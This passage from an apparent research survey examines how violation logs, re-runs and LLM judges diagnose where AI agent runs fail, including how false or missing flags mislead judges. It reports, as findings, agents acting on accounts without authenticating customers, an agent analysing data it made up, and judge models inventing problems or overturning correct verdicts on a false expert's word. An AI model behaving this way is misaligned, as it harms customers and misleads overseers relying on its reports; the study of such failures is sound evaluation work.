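Annotators marked an average of 6.7 failures per Magentic-One run. About 30 of the 44 runs had at least two failures, and the rest had one each. The runs with multiple failures therefore averaged more than nine, so even with a perfect log, an engineer would have to rule out about eight real errors per run.

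Some of these errors are repeats. In one run, the system asked WebSurfer six times between steps 5 and 25 to take a snapshot of a YouTube video, which WebSurfer had no way to do. An engineer who looked at any of the six flags would find the same problem.

Errors that the agent recovers from are more misleading because they point to a different problem from the one that made the run fail. Examples are WebSurfer's early failures in the run with the invented file path and the missing authentication in the T-shirt run. A check that reads only the steps up to the error doesn't cover the recovery, so it has to flag these errors the same way as fatal ones.

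### Breaches that leave the outcome unchanged

AgentPex's airline run received full reward from τ²-bench, and AgentPex also marked the final state as correct, but it still raised nine flags over wording and procedure. If the agent had also cancelled a third booking by mistake, the same nine flags could have appeared in the log without explaining the failure.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 424 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Claude received full reward in 58 of its 140 runs, and 48 of those 58 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation.

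Their figures also suggest that a violation is weak evidence of failure. At least 128 of Claude's 140 runs contained one. About 83% of the successful runs did, so at least 80 of the 82 unsuccessful runs did too. The likelihood ratio is about 98% over 83%, or 1.2, so learning that one of these runs contained a violation would hardly change the odds that it had failed.

Scores that account for the number and severity of violations do somewhat better. Across all three models, AgentPex's score for compliance with output rules averaged 56.9 in unsuccessful runs and 70.2 in successful ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.68, meaning that a randomly chosen unsuccessful run would score lower than a randomly chosen successful one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A threshold of 65 caught 48% of the failures.

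The link is weak mainly because τ²-bench rewards the final state of the database and what the agent tells the customer, and many rules concern neither. Some failures also leave no trace in the conversation, so AgentPex cannot detect them. Inaccurate flags are probably not the cause. Sharma and colleagues had people review 13 of the flagged violations from the telecom tasks, and all 13 flags were correct, though the sample is small enough that the true share of false flags could still be as high as 20%.

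Whether a violation is harmless depends on what happened in the run as well as which rule was broken. Claude skipped the required calculator tool 11 times and did the arithmetic in its reply. In one case it added $248 and $259 and correctly got $507. If it had got the sum wrong, the same violation could have been the critical failure.

A breach that is harmless in a benchmark can still be serious in practice. In seven instances, o4-mini changed accounts without authenticating the customer. This does no harm when the simulated customer is who they claim to be, but a real airline could not accept it. An auditor should keep such flags, even when an engineer looking for the cause of a failure sets them aside.

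An error that would normally make a run fail may make no difference if the run can no longer succeed. The shop run with the unspecified black lamp also contains the early modification that locked the order and prevented the customer from changing a backpack. The lamp error occurred at step 24 and the modification at step 27. The annotators marked step 24 as critical because the agent could no longer match the reference solution after it. A flag at step 27 would identify a serious mistake, but correcting that mistake would not have made the run succeed.

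### Testing causation by re-running the agent

These judgments about cause all come from people reading a record. A more direct test is to restart the agent just before and just after a suspect step and compare how often it succeeds. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with coding agents. They define the value of a prefix as the agent's chance of success if it continues from there:

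V(t) = probability of success from the state after step t, with the remaining steps

drop at t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

In a failed run, the agent's chance of success starts at V(0), its usual success rate on the task, and ends at zero. The drops across all steps therefore add up to V(0), and dividing each drop by V(0) gives that step's share of the loss. A step that improves the agent's chances has a negative share. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop.

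This gives each kind of violation a different pattern:

| Violation | Chance of success before the step | Change at the step | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Above zero | Falls | Stays low |
| Symptom of a lost run | Near zero | None | Stays near zero |
| Recovered error | Above zero | May fall | Rises if it fell |
| Harmless breach | Any level | None | Unaffected |

V may not drop after an error that the agent later corrects. If an agent that forgets to authenticate a customer almost always authenticates them later, the continuations will include that recovery and V will barely change.

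Shen and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They took failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent solved between two and six times, because a run cannot lose a chance of success that it never had. They then proceeded as follows:

1. They re-executed each run's commands in a fresh copy of the environment and discarded the run if the results did not match the record. This left 47 failed runs.
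2. At every fifth step up to step 50, and every tenth step after that, they gave the agent its own history and let it continue eight times. Each continuation had the steps that remained from a budget of 100.
3. Where the success rate fell by at least 25 percentage points between two of these points, they tested steps in between to narrow down the drop. They increased the sample to 32 continuations on each side of the largest one.
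4. They looked for the point of no return, after which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%.

In a run on a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, the method traced the agent's failure to step 6. At step 5, the agent read the SubFigure class, and 9 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6, it decided the code to fix was in a different class, GridSpec, and searched for that. None of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. The search itself was harmless, but the agent had committed to a wrong diagnosis. It made its first edit at step 23, and the first explicit failure signal came at step 31.

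### How late the visible errors come

The decisive step came early in most of the 47 runs, at a median of 28% of the way through. In 35 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit. Reading or searching accounted for 81% of decisive steps and editing for 6%. Most of the agent's other steps were also reads, so reads were not especially likely to be decisive. But a search for the wrong class doesn't break any rule in a tool's schema or a policy. A constraint could catch it only if the model that wrote the constraint already treated the agent's diagnosis as possibly wrong.

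Shen and colleagues also recorded the first explicit failure signal after the agent's first edit, such as a failing test or a script that exits with an error. LiteTrajEval uses text patterns to look for signals of this kind. Forty runs had such a signal. In their run-by-run figures, it came after the decisive step in 32 runs and before it in eight, with a median lag of 23 steps. By the time it appeared, the agent had already passed the point of no return in 24 of the 40 runs.

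Part of this lag comes from the definition, which ignores errors before the first edit. Coding agents often trigger errors on purpose at that stage to reproduce a bug, so ignoring them is sensible, but it can exclude a relevant error. In one run on Django, a web framework, the agent's test script crashed at step 11, which was the decisive step, but the first signal that counted came at step 20.

The other seven runs failed silently. In one, on the Requests networking library, the agent decided at step 24 that a security fix in Python explained a proxy failure, and at step 25 it wrote a script to test the idea. Its chance of success fell from 6 in 16 to 2 in 24. It edited the code at step 35 and never saw an explicit failure signal, so a log that relied on error messages would have recorded nothing.

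An early error signal can also point to the wrong step when the agent recovers. In another Django run, the first failure signal came at step 54. Two of eight continuations from step 60 succeeded, but all eight from step 70 did. The largest drop in the success rate came after step 85, so an engineer who stopped at the first error would have missed it.

Models and a human annotator who read the run records also had trouble finding the decisive step. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to name the first mistake in each run without a violation log. Of the 162 steps the models named, 7 fell within the interval that contained the largest drop in the agent's chance of success, and 43 came after the point of no return. At 107 of the named steps, the chance of success did not fall at all. The annotator, who had a software background, named a step in each of 23 runs. Two of those steps fell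 within the interval and 10 came after the point of no return.

The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. The human did so in 1. Some of these mistakes may have been real, but the agent succeeded anyway.

The results also raise a question about the AgentRx benchmark, because its annotators identified critical steps by reading, and nobody has re-run those agents to see where the agents' chances of success fell. However, the labels for the shop tasks may be more reliable than these results suggest, because it is easier to recognise that an agent misread a list of T-shirts than that it chose the wrong part of a large program to investigate.

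### What re-running costs

The 47 curves took 15,576 continuations, or 331 per failed run. Testing only the flagged steps would take fewer. Shen and colleagues used at least 16 continuations on each side of a step that a judge had named, so testing one flag would take about 32, and testing a Magentic-One run with seven flags would take 224. However, with 16 continuations on each side, only a drop of about 30 percentage points or more is detectable.

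Finding a single decisive step is also harder than the definition suggests. In 30 of the 47 runs, no step accounted for half of the loss. In simulations by Shen and colleagues on curves with a known largest drop, their full procedure found the exact step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. The median of 28% is therefore a better guide to when these runs tended to go wrong than any single estimate is to its own run. The point of no return is more reliable because it requires only evidence that the agent almost never succeeds from there.

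The estimates also depend on the agent. A stronger model might recover from a wrong diagnosis that Qwen3.6-27B never abandoned, so the same step would cause a smaller drop. Shen and colleagues repeated the study on 60 failed runs by a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, and found a similar median position of 27%. But 58% of the weaker model's continuations ran out of steps, compared with 31% for the first model, so its curves partly reflect the step limit. When they reran ten of the first model's runs with a new limit of 100 steps after each restart, the decisive step moved later in four.

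The method also needs an environment that software can restore exactly. Even in isolated containers, only 70 of 94 runs replayed correctly, because some commands printed random values. A live website may change between attempts, and a company cannot ask a real customer to repeat a conversation hundreds of times.

Re-running has practical value where it is possible. Shen and colleagues restarted the task from scratch at points where their estimates favoured a fresh start. In the 17 runs where that point came after the agent had begun work, 66 of 136 fresh attempts succeeded (49%), compared with an estimated 25% for continuing. Selecting points this way probably exaggerates the difference. In the team's offline calculations, restarting at the steps the judges named gave no benefit, partly because the judges often named late steps and partly because those restarts would have interrupted successful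 runs.

### A strong warning near the end of a run

A flag can be good evidence that a run will fail but little evidence of where it went wrong. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) studies coding agents that explicitly notice a conflict and then act without resolving it. In one task, an agent had to reconstruct a network of causes and effects in which no arrow could point to node U. Its algorithm produced two arrows pointing to U. The agent noted the contradiction, then reversed the arrows without asking why the algorithm had produced them, and the run failed.

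Pandya and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for this pattern in 44 runs by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Claude flagged 16 runs, and 15 of them failed (94%). Of the 28 runs it didn't flag, 13 failed (46%). It flagged 15 of the 28 failed runs and 1 of the 16 successful ones, so failed runs were 8.6 times as likely to be flagged (the likelihood ratio).

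In the flagged failures, the first flag came at a median of 84% of the way through the run, with nine steps left. The decisive steps in the SWE-bench runs came at a median of 28%. The gap suggests that many of these flags mark a run already in trouble, but it is not a measured delay, because the SWE-bench runs involved a different agent and different tasks. In a database task, the agent noted four times between steps 15 and 37 that a log file it needed was missing, then continued its original search at step 38. That search may have wasted the agent's last chance, but the file was already missing.

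The result was weaker with a second model, Gemma4-31B. Flagged runs failed 75% of the time and unflagged ones 55%, but with 43 runs, that difference could easily be due to chance. Thirteen of those runs had no recorded reasoning for the detector to check.

Pandya and colleagues did not compare the flags with human labels, so the detector may be responding to something other than the pattern they define. On the Qwen runs, counting words such as "but", "however" and "wait" separated failures from successes about as well as the detector did. Agents may write more about conflicts when a task is hard or when they are already losing, in which case a flag would be a symptom of the trouble rather than evidence of its cause.

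### The earliest, last or most severe flag

An engineer who has a long violation log and can't re-run the agent still has to choose which violation to investigate first. The choice often doesn't matter in short runs, such as the retail ones, where at least 26 of 39 had only one annotated failure. It matters a great deal in the 30 Magentic-One runs with several failures.

The earliest flag has an advantage because symptoms can only come after their cause. It led to the critical step in the YouTube run and in the run with the two invalid calls. But it points to the wrong step when the agent recovers from an early error. In the T-shirt run and the run with the invented file path, the last annotated failure was the critical one.

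False flags can mislead an engineer under either rule, depending on where the critical step falls. Take again a 36-step run with ten active checks per step and a false positive rate of 1%, and suppose that the log also contains a correct flag at the critical step. If that step is step 10, the earliest flag is the right one only if there are no false flags on the nine steps before it:

0.99^(10 × 9) = 40%

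The last flag is right only if the 26 steps after it are free of false flags, and the probability of that is 0.99^(10 × 26), or 7%. If the critical step is step 27, the two figures swap. So the earliest flag is better for agents that tend to go wrong early, like the coding agents above. The last flag would be better for runs like the retail ones in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, where the labelled step was nearly always the last.

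Even the earliest flag is a poor guide if the checks respond only to visible errors. Shen and colleagues tested the rule of blaming the step just before the first explicit failure signal. On average, that step and the ones immediately before and after it accounted for 1% of the agent's lost chance of success, compared with 4% when the step was chosen at random and 16% when the best judges chose it.

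Severity is less promising, at least when a model or developer assigns it by type of rule. AgentPex treats output rules as critical and transition rules as important. It caps a run's total at the lowest critical score, and the airline run received 85 out of 100 because of four remarks about tone or opinion. In the Magentic-One run with the missing PDF, a policy block looks more serious than a mistaken belief about a download, so ranking by severity would probably have led to step 51 again. A useful severity rating would have to estimate how much a violation reduced the agent's chance of success in that run.

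Without a re-run, the best starting point is usually the earliest flagged violation that the agent did not recover from, if correcting it could plausibly have changed the result. This rule would have missed the wrong turn at step 6 of the Matplotlib run, because that step violated no constraint.

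## How do bad flags change a judge's verdict?

A judge that trusts a bad flag can reach a worse diagnosis than it would from the trajectory alone. This happened on the 44 Magentic-One runs in the February 2026 version of the AgentRx study. Barke and colleagues later measured small gains when GPT-5 judged the same kind of log, again with constraints generated in one shot. The table gives both sets of results as percentages.

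| Judge's input | Step accuracy, February | Step accuracy, later | Category accuracy, February | Category accuracy, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 31.8 | 32.6 | 36.4 | 35.6 |
| Trajectory and log | 25.0 | 34.8 | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Trajectory, log and checklist | 24.2 | 36.4 | 25.0 | 40.9 |

If there were three rounds of judging, as in the later version, the judge lost 9 of its 42 correct steps when it was given the February log. When it was also given the checklist, it lost 15 of its 48 correct categories.

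The judge's scores without a log hardly changed between the versions, so the runs probably did not become easier to diagnose. A change in the flags more likely explains the difference. The later version describes an optional stage in which a language model removes constraints that look unreliable before the judge sees the log. However, the reversal remains unexplained, because Barke and colleagues do not say whether the later results used this stage, or how much accuracy varies when the model writes a new set of constraints for the same runs.

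In the later version, logs still lowered category accuracy in some cases. On Flash, a one-shot log lowered it from 58.7% to 53.2%. When the judge already had the checklist, adding a step-by-step log lowered it from 62.7% to 59.5%.

### An unreachable endpoint

One Flash run shows how a log can lead a judge to the wrong category. A Kusto query failed because of a problem with the endpoint, the network address that receives queries, so the correct category was system failure. But most of the flags were about the agent's query, such as whether it appeared in the plan and targeted the right cluster.

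The KustoAgent flag described earlier comes from a check of this kind. All three of its candidate categories attribute the failure to the agent, so a judge that chose from them could not select system failure.

Constraints mostly test what the agent did, so when the infrastructure fails, they may produce several flags on the agent and none on the cause. A constraint on the tool's response, such as requiring a valid result, could also have logged the endpoint error.

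The number of flags can also mislead a judge. Suppose a judge reads the run and puts the odds at 4 to 1 that the endpoint, rather than the query, caused the failure, and that a flag on the query is twice as likely if the query is the cause as if the endpoint is. One flag lowers the odds to 2 to 1, so the judge still blames the endpoint. If it counts three such flags as independent evidence, the odds fall to 1 to 2 and it blames the query. But checks that all compare the query with the same plan tend to fire together, so the extra flags should change the odds very little.

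For an invalid invocation, the taxonomy checklist has the judge check whether the tool reported a malformed request and whether the error was mainly a connection problem. Answering those questions from the tool's output would rule out the category that the flags suggest. This may partly explain why the checklist without the log did best on Flash.

### Committing to a step too early

A judge that chooses the step in one call and the category in the next can carry an error from the first call into the second. Suppose the agent sends a flagged query at step 2 and the connection fails at step 3. If the judge picks step 2, the second call is likely to attribute the failure to the query, because nothing at that step points to a connection problem. A judge that chooses the step and category together can switch to step 3 because the query does not explain the failure. Barke and colleagues identify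 such carried-over errors as a general weakness of two-stage judging.

On average, though, separate calls did not reduce category accuracy. With the step-by-step log on Flash, they lowered step accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4% but raised category accuracy from 59.5% to 65.9%. Category accuracy also rose on τ-bench and Magentic-One. Both measures fell only on RelWork. A second call can be devoted to the category definitions, and this benefit may outweigh the errors carried over from the first call.

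Barke and colleagues also tried the opposite order, in which the judge chooses a category first and receives the log only when it looks for the step. In this order, the log changed step accuracy by −1.7 to +3.3 percentage points across the four domains. A judge that has already chosen a category may be harder to mislead, but it also gains less from good flags.

This reading is tentative. According to the paper, when the judge chooses the step first, it also receives the log only at the second stage. Yet adding the log in that order raised step accuracy on Magentic-One from 23.5% to 34.1%. The log could not have raised step accuracy if the judge's choice were already final, so the second call may have been able to revise the step.

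### A false note from an expert

The AgentRx results show that a log can lower accuracy, but they don't show how the judge's reasoning changed. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving judges a note that contained no evidence. Each judge decided whether an agent had completed its task, and had the full trajectory and tools for checking the result, such as database queries, file inspection or web search.

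The experiment covered about 980 runs from five datasets of database, file, web research, command-line and programming tasks. For each run and judge, it had two parts:

1. The judge assessed the run three times without a note, and Brown and colleagues took the majority verdict.
2. The judge assessed it three more times with a note that contradicted that verdict. The note said that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident that it had succeeded, or that it had failed.

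Automatic tests supplied the correct answers. The note was therefore false whenever the judge had been right and true whenever it had been wrong.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without the note (%) | Accuracy with the note (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76.3 | 62.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 70.5 | 62.8 |
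| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72.1 | 67.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 74.7 | 75.1 |

Although Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note, it was the least accurate when given the note's false claim about the run.

All four judges gave way more often when they had been wrong, so their own evidence still had some influence. But a note that always disagrees with the judge helps only if it reverses more wrong verdicts than right ones. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were each right about three times as often as they were wrong, so to break even they had to give way at three times the rate when they were wrong. Sonnet 4.6 did, giving way 33% of the time when it was wrong and 11% when it was right. Opus 4.7 gave way at only 1.7 times the rate.

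The expert's notes were unusually forceful. Brown and colleagues also tested a weaker remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the run and thought the agent might not have finished. Averaged over judges and datasets, the weaker remark overturned 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the expert's notes.

### Finding the right evidence and overruling it

Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compare each harmful reversal with the same judge's work on the run without a note to find out how the judges went wrong. The models sorted the reversals into over-trust, fabrication and shallow investigation.

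Over-trust means the judge finds the right evidence but follows the note anyway. In one run, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there with correct fields, but still marked the run as failed, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Over-trust accounted for 75% of the harmful reversals by Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Sonnet 4.6.

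In one case, the judge fabricated a problem. An agent had sorted nine files into folders by size, and the judge checked the sizes and found every file in the right place. The judge then claimed that the agent had worked in a backup folder and that the real test would check a different folder, although its own check had shown that this was the folder being evaluated.

One case of shallow investigation involved a task that required the agent to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees. The agent instead created its own tables with 12 rows and analysed those. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, discovered the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. With a note saying that the work was complete, the judge stopped after 11 calls and rated it 95% complete. It noticed that the agent seemed to have made up the data but treated this as a minor concern.

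The open-weight judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, showed more of a mix of the three patterns. This matters for preventing such errors because requiring more checks could help with shallow investigation, but it won't help a judge that already has the right answer and abandons it.

The two Claude judges reversed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more turns, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.23. The extra investigation may not be the cause, because difficult runs probably take more turns and also leave more room for doubt. For the open-weight judges, the correlation was negative.

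### How a flag is worded

AgentRx's flags come from software, and a judge might discount them more readily than it would an expert's opinion. Brown and colleagues tested this with Sonnet 4.6 on a task closer to failure diagnosis. The judge read a failed run and marked which of seven or nine error categories it contained. They then gave the judge a note stating that the run contained every category, and measured how many of the previously unmarked categories it now marked.

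The judge marked 80% of the remaining categories when the note came from a domain expert, 54% when it came from an automated checker, and 38% when it came from an earlier language model judge. It also marked more categories when a checker's note was more confident, with 62% marked when the note said the run "definitely" contained the errors and 22% when it said "possibly".

The largest difference was between notes that asserted an error and notes that asked the judge to check for one. The judge marked 65% of the remaining categories when the note said that an expert's review had found the errors, and 22% when it said that the review had flagged them and that the judge should verify them.

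AgentRx's log uses the assertive form, listing each entry as a numbered violation under the heading "Executable check violation with grounded evidence". Brown and colleagues' results suggest that a judge might rely less on false flags if the log presented every flag as a question to check. The judge might also rely less on true flags. Barke and colleagues have not compared the two forms.

Unlike these notes, a flag in an AgentRx violation log names a step and includes evidence, so the judge can compare the claim with the trajectory. That could make a false flag easier to reject, but evidence that looks precise could also make it more convincing. The category test also had no correct answers to compare against, so it measures how far the note moved the judge, not how many of the added categories were wrong.

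### When the log is silent

A missing flag can also mislead a judge. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with technical standards for the internet. The judge read an answer citing a standard and had to decide whether that standard was still in force on a given date. It also received the title, date and abstract of the cited standard and of a newer one.

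Shah and colleagues used 48 standards that newer ones had replaced, so answers citing the old ones were wrong. The judges could often infer this by comparing the two texts. In some conditions, they also received a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it no longer revealed 24 of the errors. The table shows how many of these 24 each judge caught.

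| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record at all. With the "in force" line, Gemini missed 22 of the 23 errors it had otherwise caught, and passed all 22 answers without comment. Shah and colleagues saw the losses again when they deleted a different random half of the replacements, although the two sets shared 12 of their 24 errors.

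The "no replacement recorded" line most resembles AgentRx's log because it was true and reported only an absence. A judge that receives flags for steps 4 and 9 may likewise pay less attention to step 7, even if no check tested that step. The comparison is imperfect because the judges in this study received an explicit statement about the document in question, whereas AgentRx's log has no entry for an unflagged step.

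### What a warning restores

A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude. The improvement was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude returned to its original score, but it had lost only eight catches, too few for the improvement to be significant after correction for the number of tests. Gemma recovered less than half of its lost catches.

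The warning also brought back false alarms. Shah and colleagues had included 48 correct answers that cited an older standard which a newer one had amended but not replaced. The record rightly listed the older standard as in force.

| Judge | False alarms with no record | With the record | With the record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
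| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 |

When warned that some entries in the record were unreliable, Gemini and GPT-5.5 had almost the same catches and false alarms as they had with no record. The warning gave them no way to tell which entries those were, and it seems to have made them disregard the record, including its correct entries.

Brown and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added one line to Sonnet 4.6's instructions, warning that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial and telling the judge to reach its own conclusion. Without that line, the expert's note in this test overturned 18% of the judge's correct verdicts and corrected 30% of its wrong ones. Adding the line reduced those figures to 5% and 12%.

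For a judge that is right on 75 of 100 runs, the note without the warning would overturn about 13.5 correct verdicts and fix 7.5 wrong ones, a net loss of six. With the warning, it would overturn 3.75 correct verdicts and fix 3 wrong ones, a net loss of less than one. The warning prevents most of the loss, but the judge still does no better than it would without the note.

If a warning leads the judge to ignore a good violation log, the judge may lose more information than it would by ignoring the expert's note. The note contained no information about the run beyond its disagreement with the judge, but a log may contain a recount that the judge could not easily do itself.

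Other instructions that Brown and colleagues tested protected verdicts less. When the judge had to cite a specific piece of evidence for each requirement, the note still led it to reverse 16% of correct verdicts, as one would expect if the judge already has the evidence and overrules it. Shah and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Liu and Gao in which language models auditing code missed more problems after seeing falsely reassuring results from a static analysis tool. Instructions did not reliably help the models catch those problems either.

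### The warning in AgentRx's prompt

Barke and colleagues do not report how AgentRx's judge performs when its prompt omits the warning about false and irrelevant flags, so the warning's effect is unknown. The prompt in the February version already contained the warning, so it did not prevent the losses in that version.

But the prompt also instructs the judge to use the violations to identify the step and category, and it doesn't specify which kinds of check are often wrong. AgentRx presents both the T-shirt recount and the check on KustoAgent's query as violations, so a judge has no reason to trust the recount more.

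An experiment could measure the warning's effect by giving the same judge the same trajectories and logs with and without it. It would need to count both the diagnoses that false flags made wrong and those that true flags corrected, because overall accuracy could stay the same if the warning reduced both. Results from the other two studies suggest it might reduce both, but neither study tested violation logs, so their effect sizes may not carry over.

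Changing the format of the judge's answer could also reveal more of what the judge notices. Shah and colleagues added an option for reporting that the record conflicted with the texts. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors missing from the record, most of which it had otherwise passed without comment. The other judges used it three times at most. AgentRx's answer format has no such option, and adding one might show a developer when a judge has noticed that a flag contradicts the trajectory. Even with the option, however, Gemini did not identify any of the 24 errors as replaced standards.

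### Recording evidence before the verdict

A judge could also write down its evidence before giving a verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tried this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with judges that compared a language model's summary with one from older software. They showed the judges correct labels, swapped labels or meaningless badges and measured whether the rankings and explanations changed.

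In Tapwal and colleagues' three-stage method, the judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, citing passages from the source. It can't edit these notes once they are written. It then scores each summary from the notes alone, and the scores determine the ranking. The researchers found that labels and badges substantially influenced judges, and that locking the notes greatly reduced this influence.

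In failure diagnosis, the judge could list the suspect steps and quote the relevant messages before it received the log. It would then have to cite something in the trajectory to justify any later change. Under this rule, a judge that had noted the 200 correct records in the database run could not have failed the run on the expert's word alone. But the rule has to cover the verdict as well as the evidence, because Brown and colleagues' judges often recorded the right facts and still reached the wrong conclusion.

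Strictly locking the judge's notes would also keep the judge from correcting its own mistakes. If it miscounted the T-shirts, for example, it could not use the programmatic recount to fix the number. The judge would need permission to revise a note when a flag provided evidence that it could verify in the trajectory.

### Acting on a wrong diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis does more harm if someone uses it to change the agent or repair its work. In another of Brown and colleagues' cases, an agent had correctly moved 21 files into new folders. After reading the false note, the judge confirmed that the agent had moved them all but rated the task only 45% complete, because it now found some placements debatable. If a developer had passed that verdict to an agent as feedback, the agent could have moved files that were already in the right place.

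Caution is warranted even when no flag is wrong, because Shen and colleagues found no overall benefit from restarting agents at the steps judges named. A system that automatically passes flags to an agent should therefore first check them against the trajectory or the environment, especially when the agent's next action could undo correct work.

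## How can false flags be filtered out?

A filter that removes false flags usually removes some correct ones too, so its value depends on the ratio between the two. If a filter keeps a share *a* of the correct flags and a share *b* of the false ones, then:

odds that a flag is correct afterward = odds before × a / b

The check in the earlier example raised 16 correct flags and 49 false ones, a precision of 25%. A filter that kept 12 correct flags and 12 false ones would raise the precision to 50%. But 8 of the 20 violations would then be missing from the log: the 4 that the check missed and the 4 that the filter removed.

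### Discarding unclear evidence

In AgentRx's semantic checks, the evaluating model is instructed to mark each criterion as a clear pass, a clear failure or unclear, and then to discard the unclear ones. It reports a violation only if a clear failure remains, so a step passes if every criterion is unclear.

Suppose the agent in the online shop proposes cancelling order 1001 and asks whether a refund to the customer's credit card is acceptable. The customer replies, "That works," which might accept both the cancellation and the form of the refund, or only the form of the refund. A model that had to decide whether the customer consented might flag the cancellation, but AgentRx's rule lets it mark the consent as unclear and pass the step. This avoids a false flag if the customer meant both, but misses an unauthorised cancellation if the customer meant only the refund. The evaluating model records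 that the criterion was unclear, but the judge doesn't receive this record because the violation log omits every step that passed.

The instructions treat missing evidence the same way as ambiguous evidence. This causes a problem for the confirmation check, which looks for the absence of the customer's agreement. If the customer's last message before the cancellation only asks how long refunds take, the record shows that the customer did not agree at that point. But if the evaluating model's window of events starts too late to include the relevant exchange, the model can't determine from the record whether the customer agreed. The model has to distinguish these cases by itself.

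Kekatos and colleagues' AgentDojo runs contain no recorded approvals. In those runs, a check that treated every missing approval as unclear would have removed all the false flags, but also every flag on a successful attack.

Programmatic checks can also fail to return a verdict. The T-shirt function stops with an error if it finds no number in the agent's message or no earlier output from the product tool. But according to the check's written description, it is a violation for the agent to give a count without first looking up the product. Unless the software treats the error as a violation, the check would miss an invented count.

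Barke and colleagues do not report how often their checks find the evidence unclear, or how many real violations they miss as a result.

### Diagnostic contracts

*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) offers a way to distinguish an event that did not happen from one that was not recorded. A diagnostic contract defines what counts as a violation and, separately, which record can establish it. The contract also specifies when that record is complete, because only a complete record can show that something did not happen.

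In Han's main example, a team of agents chooses between two verdicts, BETA and DELTA, by adding up the weights of the reports for each. Two independent reports, each with a weight of two, support BETA. Two others, each with a weight of three, support DELTA, but both are copies of one news story, and the team's admission rule counts copies once. BETA should win by four to three. In one run, the admission step counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead by six to four, but the agent that combined the reports noticed the duplication and answered BETA.

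The team's public messages are equally consistent with a run in which the admission step worked. Only the log of that step shows the violation, so the contract makes this log the authoritative record. Han wrote contracts for four mechanisms, and each includes a similar case that does not count.

| Mechanism | Violation | Record that can establish it | Similar case that does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
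| Routing | Required information does not reach the agent that needs it | The input that the agent received | The decision did not need the missing information |
| Admission | The system accepts or weighs evidence against its rules | The admission decision and the origin of each report | The system correctly rejects or merges suspicious reports |
| Shared state | The system loses or overwrites a relevant item, or lets it go out of date | The state before and after the update | The change affects an item that the task does not use |
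| Action | A correct decision does not become a valid action | The submitted action and its receipt | The decision itself was wrong |

To reach a verdict, one considers every complete run that could have produced the available records E. Call this set W(E). The violation is:

- supported if every run in W(E) breaks the rule
- ruled out if no run in W(E) breaks it
- unknown otherwise

Removing a record either leaves W(E) unchanged or adds runs to it. Losing records can therefore change a violation from supported to unknown, but never to ruled out.

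A contract for the shop's confirmation rule could define the authoritative record as the whole exchange between the agent's proposal and the tool call. If that exchange is complete and contains no agreement, the violation is supported. If part of it is missing, the verdict is unknown. AgentRx would report the second case as a pass, which hides the fact that part of the record is missing.

Han tested the idea on 1,536 packages of records from runs in which one mechanism was either broken or intact. Half the packages lacked a decisive record, so the correct answer for them was "unknown". One language model judged the packages using three prompts.

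| Prompt | Valid answers | Definite verdicts where the answer was "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| General definitions of the four mechanisms | 1,536 | 576 of 768 (75%) |
| Contracts | 1,199 | 53 of 533 (10%) |
| Contracts and worked examples | 1,031 | 8 of 435 (2%) |

Not all of the unfounded verdicts would be false flags, because some claim that a rule was kept. With complete records, the general prompt identified all 192 violations, flagged none of 192 sound cases, and flagged at most two of 64 cases designed to look like violations. The improvement therefore probably came more from the rules about missing records than from the descriptions of similar cases.

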